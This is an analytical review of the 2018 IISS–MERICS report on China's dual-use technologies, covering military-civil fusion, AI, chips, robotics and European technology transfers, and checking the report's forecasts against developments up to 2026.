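# "Emerging technology dominance": the 2018 IISS–MERICS report on China's dual-use technologies and Europe

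## The report and the policy debate of 2018

*Emerging technology dominance*, by Meia Nouwens and Helena Legarda, is a 28-page policy report on China's pursuit of technologies with both civilian and military uses, and what it means for Europe's economy and defence. Nouwens and Legarda worked at two think tanks, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. The report covers six fields: space, cyber, quantum technology, artificial intelligence, automated systems (chiefly drones and self-driving vehicles) and robotics. It came out in December 2018, when the United States was already in open dispute with China over technology and the European Union was still deciding how to respond.

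### The authors and their argument

The IISS, founded in 1958, studies defence and security worldwide. Nouwens was its Research Fellow for Chinese Defence Policy and Military Modernisation, and had earlier worked for the EU's diplomatic service in Taipei, according to her MERICS profile. MERICS studies only China. The private foundation Stiftung Mercator set it up in 2013 because Germany had little research on contemporary China despite its extensive trade with the country, according to the foundation's *Explaining China*. Legarda worked at MERICS on Chinese defence and foreign policy, and had earlier worked at the EU's delegation to China, according to her MERICS profile. The two institutes also ran a joint China Security Project, which Nouwens co-led, according to the Lowy Institute's profile of her.

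Nouwens and Legarda argue that the Chinese government steers ministries, companies and universities towards the same short list of technologies, pays for much of the work, shields Chinese firms from foreign competitors and gathers know-how abroad. Europe has no equivalent, since the EU and its member states run separate programmes that sometimes contradict one another and guard their research unevenly. As a result, Nouwens and Legarda say, China is catching up with Europe or has passed it in most of the six fields. They want Europe to protect its innovation through tighter checks on foreign investment and exports, and to promote it through funding, education and a common plan. They do not want Europe to copy the Chinese system. They also deny that this is a zero-sum race, and they favour joint research with China where no security interest is at stake.

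### Fusion, leapfrogging and Made in China 2025

Dual-use technology means goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses, such as satellite navigation, which guides both delivery vans and missiles. Governments have long required licences to export them, but the old lists of controlled items suited those with a fairly clear military use, such as special alloys or machine tools. Artificial intelligence is harder to list because commercial firms do most of the development for commercial reasons, and a military application may come later or not at all.

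Military-civil fusion, which Nouwens and Legarda call "civil–military integration", is China's policy of joining its civilian and military research and industry. The policy gained weight under Xi Jinping, whose government lowered the barriers that had kept private companies out of arms production. In 2017 the Communist Party created a Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development to oversee it. "Emerging technology dominance" reports that in 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew a record swarm of fixed-wing drones, using commercial models from a private firm, Skywalker Technology. It also cites Guangdong Hongda Blasting, a private maker of basic ordnance that exhibited a supersonic cruise missile at China's 2018 air show.

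Some of their other evidence is weaker. The party had placed committees inside more than 35 Chinese technology companies, which shows that it supervised those firms politically but not that they worked for the armed forces. Nouwens and Legarda concede that state-owned companies still dominated the defence sector and that bringing private firms in "remains a challenge". In June 2018 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, on military uses of AI and quantum technology. It also describes fusion as a national strategy that still faces considerable obstacles.

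China's military aim in developing these technologies is what Nouwens and Legarda call "leapfrogging". The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could take the lead without passing through every stage of development by concentrating on weapons and methods that nobody has yet mastered, instead of trying to match the United States ship for ship and aircraft for aircraft, in categories where the Americans have decades of experience. CNAS likewise describes a PLA that hopes to "leap ahead" of the United States, in line with Xi's call for a "world-class" military by mid-century. The strategy depends on the new technologies mattering in war as much as their advocates expect, and Nouwens and Legarda allow that some of them may not.

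On the civilian side the central document is Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015. It names ten sectors for state support:

- new energy vehicles
- next-generation information technology
- biotechnology
- new materials
- aerospace
- ocean engineering and high-tech ships
- railways
- robotics
- power equipment
- agricultural machinery

A companion policy, Internet Plus, was to build up the mobile internet, cloud computing and big data. Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus came before the 13th Five-Year Plan, which took them up. Nouwens and Legarda reverse this order, writing that the government presented the plan at the party congress of 2012 and that the two policies then "emerged". The plan covers 2016 to 2020, as Adam Segal (2017) told a committee of the US Congress, and China's legislature adopted it in March 2016, according to the Council of the European Union's *Think Tank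 Review special issue on China* (2018). The mistake is odd in a chapter about how Chinese planning works, but it does little harm to the argument.

### The policy tools

That chapter contains a table titled "China's innovation toolbox", with eleven entries beginning with military-civil fusion and ending with industrial espionage. The list explains little, and most of the explanation around it follows *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology*, a chapter in the 2017 annual report of the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. Nouwens and Legarda cite the commission, and some of their phrasing is close to its own. Readers can also learn how the tools operate from the American chapter.

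The State Council, China's cabinet, first picks the industries and issues a national plan for each. Ministries and local governments then write more detailed plans before handing out support. The Five-Year Plans, the sector plans, and the targets for output and market share in the table all belong to the planning stage. A localisation target is the share of a market that Chinese products should hold by a given year, so foreign suppliers can see in advance how much business they stand to lose.

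The state also puts money into research, innovation centres and national champions, the companies it favours so that they lead their sector. The best-known figure in the chapter is 1.7 trillion renminbi (about $250 billion) of central state funding since 2014. USCC calculated it by adding up eight announcements, the largest of which was 720 billion renminbi for a semiconductor fund. Another 150 billion consisted of credit lines. The total is therefore what the government had promised, not what it had spent, and Nouwens and Legarda do write "announced". They are less careful with research spending. They report that the Chinese government's outlay grew by 350% between 2005 and 2015 and "now does not lag far behind that of the US", but USCC was comparing all research spending, public and private, and put China at about 75% of the American level.

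China protects its home market in several ways. Public bodies buy Chinese goods; in 2012, for example, the central government told its agencies to buy only Chinese car brands. Regulators write standards that exist nowhere else, such as an encryption rule for bank cards that forced Visa and MasterCard to redesign their cards. Foreign cloud companies had to work through a local partner to run data centres in China, while Chinese cloud companies could open theirs freely in the United States.

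Selective foreign investment means letting foreign firms in while they are useful. According to USCC, Beijing listed foreign investment in the car industry as "encouraged" from 1994 to 2010, "permitted" from 2011 and "restricted" in 2015, by which time domestic manufacturers could compete. Recruiting foreign scientists is another such method, which Nouwens and Legarda discuss but leave out of their table. The main scheme, the Thousand Talents Program, had brought more than 4,000 foreigners to Chinese laboratories and companies since 2008. Unlike everything else in the table, espionage is illegal in the countries where it happens. Many governments use subsidies and procurement rules in milder forms.

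Industrial robots show how the legal tools connect:

1. Made in China 2025 named robotics as one of its ten sectors.
2. In October 2015 the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the State Council, published a roadmap with numbers. Chinese-made industrial robots were to hold 50% of the domestic market by 2020 and 70% by 2025.
3. At least 21 cities and five provinces then pledged a combined 40 billion renminbi (about $6 billion) in robotics subsidies.

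Local governments subsidised both the makers and the buyers of robots. The USCC estimated that subsidies made up about a tenth of operating revenue at two Chinese robot makers, Siasun and Estun, and that buyers got back 15 to 30% of the purchase price. This gave local factory owners a reason to automate and local robot makers a reason to expand before they were profitable.

Nouwens and Legarda describe the 50% target as a share of the domestic market in their chapter on policy tools, but as a share of the global market in their section on robotics. The domestic version is right, since the commission's chart of the roadmap's targets measures domestic market share. Supplying half of its own robots would reduce a country's imports, but supplying half of the world's would mean displacing the German and Japanese manufacturers almost everywhere.

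The American chapter also describes drawbacks for China that Nouwens and Legarda leave out. Subsidies gave China 71% of world solar module production by 2016, but they also led to far more capacity than the country could use, a collapse in prices and, in the commission's judgement, weak incentives to innovate. Nouwens and Legarda write only that the approach "has reaped some rewards", though the solar example does not show whether it worked in their six fields.

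### Washington, Brussels and the missing discussion

American policy had already hardened by the time the report appeared. The US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Chinese technology-transfer practices in August 2017. On March 22, 2018, President Trump announced action against China based on that investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Trade Issues*. DIUx, the Pentagon unit that works with commercial technology companies, had studied Chinese investment in American start-ups. In August 2018 Congress widened the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that can block foreign takeovers on security grounds. In October Vice President Mike Pence accused the Communist Party of using Made in China 2025 to seek control of 90% of the world's most advanced industries.

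Europe was also acting, but more slowly. Germany, France and Italy had pressed for a common system of investment screening, the government review of foreign takeovers for security risks. On November 20, 2018, EU negotiators agreed on its outline, which was mainly a framework for sharing information and left each final decision to the member state. Nouwens and Legarda cite a news report on the agreement. When they called on Europe to act a few weeks later, they objected to how little this first step would oblige anyone to do.

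"Emerging technology dominance" also says that existing literature dealt largely with the United States and China, and that "a serious public discussion is yet to take shape" about what Chinese innovation policy meant for the EU. This goes too far as a statement about China and technology in general. In December 2016, MERICS had published a long study of Made in China 2025 and its consequences for industrial countries, which the report cites. Legarda had also co-written, with four others, the July 2017 study *China's Emergence as a Global Security Actor: Strategies for Europe* (Huotari, Gaspers et al., 2017).

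The special issue from the library of the Council of the European Union, which lists think-tank studies on China that the library selected between September 2016 and February 2018, provides a rough check. Many of the studies concern trade, investment or the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure abroad. Others include a European Parliament paper on investment screening, a study of China as a science and technology power by the Brussels institute Bruegel, and one on the Russian and Chinese defence industries by the EU's own security institute. No title mentions dual-use technology or military-civil fusion. Titles are weak evidence of what the studies cover, and the list ends ten months before the report. Still, it supports a narrower version of the claim, that Europeans were discussing Chinese investment and industry at length, and Chinese defence somewhat, but seldom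 the connection between them.

### The evidence behind the report

The report is a desk study with 108 notes and no section on method. Nouwens and Legarda drew on Chinese plans and laws, work by other institutes and a great deal of journalism, repeatedly citing Reuters and the South China Morning Post. For China's share of world AI funding they relied on China Daily, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. They collected no data of their own and name no interviewees. They do not explain how they chose their six fields. Cyber has a section although it is absent from their opening list of Chinese priorities, while hypersonic weapons are on that list but have no section. The American commission, by comparison, held a public hearing in March 2017, paid for outside research and consulted officials and industry experts before writing its chapter.

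This kind of evidence is good enough for some purposes. Published plans are the best available record of what the Chinese government wanted, in which sectors and by what date, and local officials had reason to take the targets seriously. Press reports can establish that a particular company was sold or that a prosecutor brought a particular charge. It was useful to bring this material together for readers in Brussels, who had mostly seen it in pieces.

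"Emerging technology dominance" cannot show how much of the promised money arrived, or what the PLA did with a technology once it had it. The report often signals this with the word "reportedly", and it states outright that the extent of China's progress in cyber is unclear. In most of its European cases, know-how did reach China, so they do not show how many partnerships and takeovers ended without any military benefit. Secondhand figures are a further risk. The text attributes the figure of 1.7 trillion renminbi to the American commission, but the note cites the MERICS study of December 2016, which came out before the government had announced three of the eight items in the sum.

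The largest gap concerns Europe. To show that China was level with Europe or ahead of it in most of the six fields, "Emerging technology dominance" needed some measure of where Europe stood, but it gives almost none. Its numerical comparisons are between China and the United States, on drone patents, mobile phone users and research spending, or between China, the United States and Israel, on sales of armed drones.

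## What the report claimed about AI and five other technologies, and what followed

For each of the six fields, Nouwens and Legarda list the Chinese plans and institutions behind it, describe recent achievements, and end with a box of two or three questions headed "What to watch for". Eight years later, these questions make the report easier to check than most policy writing. They give AI the most space because they expected it to improve drones, missiles, cyber operations and robots as well as civilian industry.

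### Money, users and data

Nouwens and Legarda wrote that China aimed to overtake the West in AI by 2025 and to be a global leader by 2030, with AI and related industries worth 11 trillion renminbi ($1.6 trillion). Their only source for this is a story by the Australian broadcaster ABC News. The goals go back to the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, and the report gives the 2030 goal accurately. *'AI is the key to global power status'* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes the plan as seeking "world-leading levels" in AI theory, technology and applications by that year. For 2025, the plan called for major breakthroughs in theory and a world-leading level in some technologies and applications, which is much less than overtaking the West. The 11 trillion combines 1 trillion for the AI industry itself with 10 trillion for related industries.

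"Emerging technology dominance" described China as "already well-placed" to reach these goals and gave three kinds of evidence. Chinese companies had received 48% of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu already used AI in many of their services. China also had more data, which the report illustrated by comparing its 1.4 billion mobile phone users with 427 million in the United States.

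The funding figure leaves out what established companies spend on their own research, and in 2018 Google, Microsoft and Facebook did much of the leading AI work in-house. The phone figures must be counts of subscriptions, not people, since the United States had only about 327 million inhabitants. The gap between the two countries mostly reflects China's population, which is about four times as large. More phones produce more data on payments, locations and photographs, which helps companies build recommendation systems and facial recognition. Such data helps much less with the large language models that came to dominate the field, because developers train those mainly on text. Much of that text comes from the open internet, where a Californian company can collect it as easily as a Chinese one.

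### The missing chips

This list does not include computing power. The AI section mentions chips once, in an endnote that includes "neural network chips" among the products in a ministry's action plan. Two of the three questions in the AI box concern the collection and storage of data, and the other is whether China will apply AI to warfare around Taiwan or in the South China Sea.

The omission was easier to excuse in 2018 than it is now. Chinese companies could still buy the best processors from Nvidia, the American firm whose chips run most AI models, and the US government restricted those sales only in October 2022. But there were warnings. In April 2018 the US government barred ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer, from buying American components, and ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. Another sign was that a semiconductor fund topped the American commission's tally of state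 support, presumably because the Chinese government thought the country was short of chips.

By late 2026 the strongest AI models came from American companies, and the best Chinese models trailed by some months. Most of these Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that China's lag could reach nine months. He blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. China therefore missed the 2025 goal as Nouwens and Legarda stated it, though it came closer than any other country. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described lower expectations in the Chinese industry.

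The best public measure of the chip shortage comes from satellite pictures of a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units on its buildings to estimate how much heat they could remove, and so how much power the computers could draw. They then used sales records to estimate which Huawei chips the site held. They put its computing capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, but even the high figure is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

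A single site could be misleading, so total production is a better measure. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei makes fewer chips, and each is less powerful. One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI, the research group behind all of these estimates, expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei matched Nvidia's memory by smuggling in ten times its domestic supply, it would produce only a ninth of the computing power.

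Electricity is one input China does have in abundance, and Nouwens and Legarda did not count it either. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap, since data centres need a lot of power. But electricity was not what held Huawei back at Horinger.

Leaving out chips also made the report less useful to its European readers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A chapter on computing power would have shown that China depended on a European firm, and pointed to a source of leverage that is not visible in figures on start-up funding and phone subscriptions.

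### AI in the Chinese armed forces

The military forecasts were broader and included fewer dates. Nouwens and Legarda expected the PLA to use AI in combat drones and drone swarms, missiles that steer themselves after launch, cyberattacks, and monitoring and early-warning systems. The PLA's concept of "system-of-systems" warfare tied these uses together. It treats modern war as a contest between whole networks of sensors, commanders and weapons, which a side can win by paralysing the other's network without destroying its forces one by one. Nouwens and Legarda also quoted two Chinese writers, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, who predicted that "brain supremacy", the ability to disrupt an enemy's thinking, would replace the struggle for control of land, sea and air.

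China has now paraded much of the hardware. Experts told Desmarais in June 2026 that China had displayed drones able to coordinate an attack, and that in 2025 it had demonstrated an AI system that helped a frigate avoid detection. They could not tell how well any of it works. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University pointed out that when state television announcers call a drone "AI-enabled", they may mean that it picks its own targets or only that it navigates by itself. Nobody has tested these weapons in a war, and the PLA has not fought one since 1979.

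Procurement documents are better evidence than parades because they record what the armed forces ask for, though a request doesn't mean that a working system exists. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown research centre, found requests for systems that recognise faces and gaits, recover deleted data, and generate or detect deepfakes. The deepfake requests fit the interest in the enemy's mind that Shen and Zhang had described.

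In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, which she wrote alone seven years later, Nouwens (2025) concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, because they lack systematic and reliable access to information. She still thinks the PLA benefits from a strong civilian AI industry, but she considers AI-enabled command, in which software helps to direct a battle, a long way off. The obstacles she lists include political risk, bias, unreliability, and shortages of talent and trustworthy data.

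The point about data conflicts with the 2018 report, which called China's access to data a "goldmine". Data from hundreds of millions of phone users does not include records of naval battles. According to Nouwens, the PLA hopes to produce some of the missing material through simulations, which would also train officers who have never seen combat. It is hard to know in advance whether a command system trained on simulated wars would be useful in a real one. She also warns that such a system would raise the risk of escalation, since other countries would not understand how the PLA was reaching its decisions.

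### The other five fields

The record for the remaining fields is mixed, and several of the questions from 2018 still have no public answer. Beijing's own announcements settle the questions about satellite navigation and self-driving cars. The usual count of industrial robots comes from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. For quantum technology and cyber operations, only expert judgements are available, including USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) and the interviews with two Sweden-based researchers in Yuan and Zhu (2025), *Military-civil fusion is a key Chinese strategy with long-term implications*.

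| Field | Claim or question in 2018 | Outcome by late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | When will the Beidou navigation system cover the whole world? China's target was 2020. | China opened the global service in July 2020, on time. | Chinese government |
| Cyber | Will China explain how the PLA and the Ministry of State Security divide the work? | The PLA has had a separate Cyberspace Force since 2024, but the division remains unclear. Zhu considers cyber the greatest Chinese risk to Europe. | Chinese government; Yuan and Zhu |
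| Quantum | Will China have a working quantum radar that detects stealth aircraft before the US does? | Chinese scientists claim advances in radar and code-breaking that outsiders find hard to confirm. | USCC |
| Automated systems: cars | Highly autonomous cars are to make up 15% of sales by 2025. | China missed the target. It approved its first two models for conditional self-driving only in December 2025. | Chinese government |
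| Automated systems: military | Will uncrewed vehicles join national exercises, and uncrewed submarines patrol disputed seas? | China showed both kinds at its parade in September 2025. A parade does not reveal how the PLA uses them. | Chinese government |
| Robotics: industry | Chinese makers are to hold 50% of the home market by 2020 and 70% by 2025. | They missed the 2020 target, and reached 57% in 2024. | International Federation of Robotics |
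| Robotics: military | Will robots replace soldiers in combat? | China has shown "robot dogs", but only in controlled settings. | Desmarais |

China did best where the engineering was already understood and the state was the main customer, as with Beidou. The robot makers also met their target, but four years late. The ministry's percentage target for cars depended on a technology that nobody had yet made to work reliably.

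Nouwens and Legarda wrote that China's progress in quantum technology "should not be overstated", because no army had yet used the technology in operations, and that its effect on warfare might never match expectations. This caution has held up well. Yuan, speaking in 2025, knew of successful Chinese tests but was still unsure whether military use had begun. In their chapter on Europe, however, Nouwens and Legarda write that Chinese advances in quantum computing "seem to be unmatched worldwide". Their own section on quantum technology offers no evidence for this, since the achievements it describes are a satellite and a communications line between Beijing and Shanghai, not computers.

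Drones were the report's strongest example of a Chinese lead. China made 70% of the world's commercial drones, and more than 70 countries had acquired Chinese models of some kind. "Emerging technology dominance" also said that sales to countries such as Nigeria, which use armed drones in combat, gave China valuable experience. That is possible, but the Nigerian operators gained the experience first, and the report does not show how much of it reached the PLA.

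A few slips make the targets harder to check. The 2020 target for driver-assisted cars is 40% of the Chinese market in one chapter and 50% of sales in another. The two figures may measure different things, but Nouwens and Legarda do not mention the difference. They date the industry road map behind the second figure to 2018, but the article they cite for it appeared in December 2016. Since there are also slips over the robot target and the Five-Year Plan, the original plans are a safer basis for judging whether China met its targets.

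### Does one-party rule give China "a clear advantage"?

Nouwens and Legarda conclude that China has "a clear advantage" because the one-party system lets Beijing direct government, industry and society towards the same goal. They write that Chinese technology companies had all been "quick to embrace" military-civil fusion, whereas Google had pulled out of a Pentagon project to analyse video with AI after its employees protested.

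There is a good case for this view. In *China’s technological development* (2025), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Sinkkonen credits the state-guided model with world-leading electric vehicles and batteries and with the largest number of AI patents. ITIF, a Washington think tank, judges in *A Policymaker’s Guide to China’s Technology Security Strategy* (2025) that China is behind in some fields, catching up in others and ahead in several of the newest. Yuan says that fusion itself has brought important results, more in linking civilian and military work from research through to mass production than in finished weapons. Zhu describes how this can work: a civilian body acquires foreign technology that it could not have bought for the armed forces, then adapts it with a military body.

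But electric cars and batteries are not among the six fields, and success there does not show that military-civil fusion works. Sinkkonen is sceptical that it does, and calls the strategy's overall success "limited". Yoram Evron's essay in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) had already raised doubts, describing a procurement system long held back by outdated technology and poorly regulated dealings between the armed forces and their suppliers.

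Even drones don't fit the argument well. DJI, the private company that came to dominate the civilian market, was founded in 2006, nine years before Made in China 2025. Nouwens and Legarda themselves attribute China's versions of American military drones to corporate espionage and theft, and say these drones were "not the direct result of government policies" that promoted domestic innovation.

The most detailed evidence on military-civil fusion comes from contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. It examines the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts and sorts them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are firms that report no state ownership.

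The results give both sides some support. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties, and China Electronics Technology Group, which was behind the 2017 drone swarm, was among the leaders. Yet nearly three-quarters of the 338 vendors were nontraditional. These nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. Private firms clearly supply the PLA with AI, and on a scale that the few examples in the 2018 report could not establish.

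The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is small for a country that spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. The true total is almost certainly higher because secret contracts are missing. Some of the "nontraditional" firms probably also have hidden ties to the state. McFaul and colleagues do not know whether the fusion policy caused any of this. A growing AI industry would have had more to sell to the armed forces in any case, as the American one does.

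They also distinguish two policies that Nouwens and Legarda blur. "Civil–military integration", the name used in the 2018 report, properly refers to a policy introduced by Deng Xiaoping in 1978 that encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods. Fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi expanded, is meant to bring civilian technology into the armed forces as well. Beijing has used the term "fusion" less in public in recent years, for reasons that McFaul and colleagues cannot determine, but its aims seem unchanged.

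Central direction can also do damage. In the early 2020s the government carried out a campaign of fines and new rules against Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. Sinkkonen finds that political control over business and research has increased since then. Nouwens and Legarda had counted the same companies among China's strengths in AI, but did not consider that the party's power to direct them could also hold them back.

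The 2018 report repeatedly describes the Strategic Support Force, set up in 2015 to run space and cyber operations, as the branch through which new technology would enter the armed forces. China dissolved it in April 2024 and divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. Nouwens and Legarda had also cited the 2017 transfer of its deputy commander, Li Shangfu, to the PLA's equipment department, which some analysts took as a sign that emerging technologies were reaching military procurement. Li became defence minister in March 2023 and lost the post that October, and in June 2024 the party expelled him for bribery. By 2025 Nouwens was suggesting that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership may turn to AI-enabled command to bypass commanders whose loyalty it doubts.

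## How European technology reached China, according to the report

Nouwens and Legarda attribute part of China's progress to technology and know-how from Europe. They argue that European rules on takeovers, exports and research were a patchwork, and that China used the gaps. Some of what it obtained went to the PLA. They expect little effect in the short term, but argue that if China came to dominate these technologies, the economic and military balance would eventually shift against Europe.

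Controls on investment and exports varied across the EU. In 2018 only 12 of the 28 member states had a system for screening foreign investment, and those 12 disagreed about which deals to examine and what counted as sensitive. EU law covered dual-use exports, but national officials decided whether to grant licences, and countries that relied on trade with China had a reason to be lenient. Nouwens and Legarda write that China had come to see Europe as a "technology piggybank".

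### The economic stakes

The economic part of the argument starts from Europe's ageing population. Nouwens and Legarda cite projections by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, that people aged 65 or over will make up 29.1% of the population by 2080. In 2017 there were about 54 people too young or too old to work for every 100 of working age, and by 2080 there would be 80. With fewer workers supporting more people, machines would have to do more of the work. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that half of the activities European workers perform could be automated. In France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, these corresponded to 62 million workers and $1.9 trillion in wages.

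These figures give Europe a reason to want robots, but an ageing country can import them, as many do. The better reason for concern is that Europe still had an advantage in engineering and high-tech components, especially in robotics and cyber security, and would lose jobs and export income if Chinese firms took that business. It might also come to depend on a supplier it did not trust. Nouwens and Legarda mention Europe's "industrial and innovation edge" but do not estimate what losing it would cost.

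### Takeovers

In 2008 the Chinese railway supplier Zhuzhou CRRC Times Electric bought Dynex Semiconductor, a British maker of high-power chips, which control large electric currents. Nouwens and Legarda write that the chips were "reportedly" fundamental to the electromagnetic catapults for the Chinese navy's new aircraft carrier. Their source is a newspaper article with a headline about whether China had used British technology to build a railgun, which is a different device. The claim is plausible, since catapults and railguns both need large bursts of current, but the report does not establish it.

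Kuka, the German robot maker, is the more famous case. The Chinese appliance manufacturer Midea bought it in 2016 for €4.4 billion, according to Hanemann and Huotari's *Record Flows and Growing Imbalances* (2017). Nouwens and Legarda report no military use of Kuka's robots, only that its German automotive partners had "reportedly" become uneasy about keeping research centres in China. The sale mattered more for its political effect, because it led Germany to tighten its takeover rules. Nouwens and Legarda write that in August 2018, before their report came out, the German government blocked the Yantai Taihai Group from buying Leifeld Metal Spinning, whose machines help to make high-specification metals for the aerospace industry.

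The earlier case of Aixtron, a German semiconductor company, would have supported the argument better than Kuka. In 2016 the German government withdrew its initial approval for a Chinese takeover of Aixtron, and the deal collapsed after the US government blocked the sale of the company's American assets. Hanemann and Huotari mention it as a takeover that raised concern because the technology had both civilian and military uses.

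Nouwens and Legarda cite a "77% increase in Chinese investment in the EU from 2015–2017" to show the scale of the problem. Their source, the paper by Hanemann and Huotari, came out in January 2017 and so could not have covered that year. The 77% is the rise from 2015 to 2016, when Chinese investment reached €35 billion. In 2017 it fell to €30 billion, according to MERICS (2018), so the increase from 2015 to 2017 was roughly 50%. The fall followed a crackdown by Beijing on money leaving the country. The crackdown complicates the idea that the government was sending companies out to buy technology, as does the largest deal of 2016, in which a group led by Tencent paid €6.7 billion for Supercell, a Finnish maker of video games. Still, advanced manufacturing made up more than a third of the value of the 2016 deals.

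Chinese investment in the EU and the United Kingdom fell for seven straight years, then recovered to €10.1 billion in 2024 and €16.8 billion in 2025, according to *Chinese Investment Rises to 7-Year High* (Kratz, Mischer and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 total was still less than half of the 2016 figure.

Chinese companies also spend the money differently now. Just over half of the 2025 total went into building new sites, mostly for electric cars and batteries, and the three largest acquisitions were in audio equipment and video games. A Chinese battery factory may bring technology into Europe instead of taking it out, but it is unclear how much of that technology stays. The battery maker CATL planned to build its Spanish plant with only Chinese workers, and Spanish critics doubted that these workers would share much knowledge.

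Some recent deals resemble those of 2018. In 2025 the Czech Republic prohibited a satellite facility of the Chinese company Emposat, and Britain prohibited a Chinese deal with the graphene company Versarien. In October a Dutch court put the chipmaker Nexperia under custodial management amid allegations of misconduct by its Chinese owner, Wingtech. Kratz and colleagues warn that governments seldom publish their reviews, so there may be many more cases.

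### Cyber espionage

The report's main European example of hacking is Siemens, the German engineering company. In November 2017 the US government charged three Chinese nationals with hacking Siemens, the credit-rating firm Moody's and Trimble, an American maker of satellite-positioning equipment, between 2011 and 2017. The defendants all worked with a Chinese security company, Guangzhou Bo Yu Information Technology.

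The charges are on record, though they are not convictions, and the other claims are less well supported. Nouwens and Legarda write that the company was "reportedly" affiliated with Unit 61398, a PLA hacking unit, and that China's interest in Siemens's research on guidance and navigation was "rumoured" to be the motive. A hacker seeking navigation technology would more likely have targeted Trimble. The US Justice Department announcement they cite refers in its title to hacking "for commercial advantage", so the Siemens case, while a good example of industrial espionage, is a poor example of technology reaching the PLA.

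"Emerging technology dominance" also cites an estimate that Europe could lose up to €60 billion in economic growth and 289,000 jobs to cyber espionage in 2018. It acknowledges that this estimate covers spying by everyone, and does not give China's share. The same passage also raises concerns about what China could do in future, though these did not involve technology that had already been transferred. A Chinese law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so the telecoms company Huawei, which was bidding to build Germany's 5G network, might have to give Beijing access to data.

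### Joint research and talent

Galileo is the EU's satellite navigation system. China joined the project as a partner in 2003 and contributed €200 million, but the EU shut it out in 2007. Nouwens and Legarda write that by then China had obtained information about Galileo, some of it dual-use, and had "reportedly" built it into its own system, Beidou. The partnership is certain and the use in Beidou is fairly likely, although they cite only a 2013 Reuters investigation for it. Europe had invited China to join, so better investment screening would have made no difference.

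The quantum satellite that China launched in August 2016 fits the argument less well. The Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger first proposed such a satellite to the European Space Agency (ESA), whose procedures, he said, were "so slow that no decision was made". Zeilinger's team then turned to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where his former doctoral student Pan Jianwei led the work. Nouwens and Legarda label this "talent acquisition" on their map of transfers, but Zeilinger went to China because Europe would not pay. If ESA had funded the project, the first quantum satellite might have been European. Stricter controls on research would only have left Zeilinger without a satellite.

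"Emerging technology dominance" also calls the satellite "a clear case" of European cooperation producing systems that the PLA then used. This contradicts its judgement that no army had yet used quantum technology in operations.

### Engines for the Chinese navy

Exports provide the best evidence that European technology strengthened the PLA. Chinese factories build civilian marine diesel engines under licence from Germany's MTU Friedrichshafen. Nouwens and Legarda write that these engines are "reportedly" used in the navy's Song-class attack submarines. The navy's Jiangkai I and II frigates run on engines from S.E.M.T. Pielstick, a French firm owned by Germany's MAN Diesel & Turbo.

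This is one of the few points in the report with solid support from elsewhere. For *Western Arms Exports to China*, a 2015 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bräuner, Bromley and Duchâtel interviewed officials and industry representatives in China, Europe and North America. They found that many Chinese submarines had German engines or French sonar, and that European transfers had played a key part in China's naval propulsion and helicopters. China had bought French military helicopters and then used French technology to make its own.

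Nouwens and Legarda chose a different helicopter case, from outside Europe. In 2012 the Canadian branch of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney pleaded guilty in an American court to violating US export law. It had sent China modified software for testing the Z-10, a new military helicopter that used commercial engines. The case shows how a civilian product can end up in a weapon, but the French helicopters would have been a better choice because they could show whether European controls worked.

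Diesel engines are also not among the report's six fields, so its strongest evidence of military benefit comes from an old mechanical technology. We can infer little from that about AI or quantum computing. A shipyard can install a finished engine, but an AI method needs data, computers and people who can adapt it, so a single sale or joint project is less likely to transfer a working capability. Bräuner and colleagues also describe foreign technology as a supplement to China's rising defence budget and its own research, though a crucial one where Chinese industry was still weak, as in engines.

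### The law on exports in 2018

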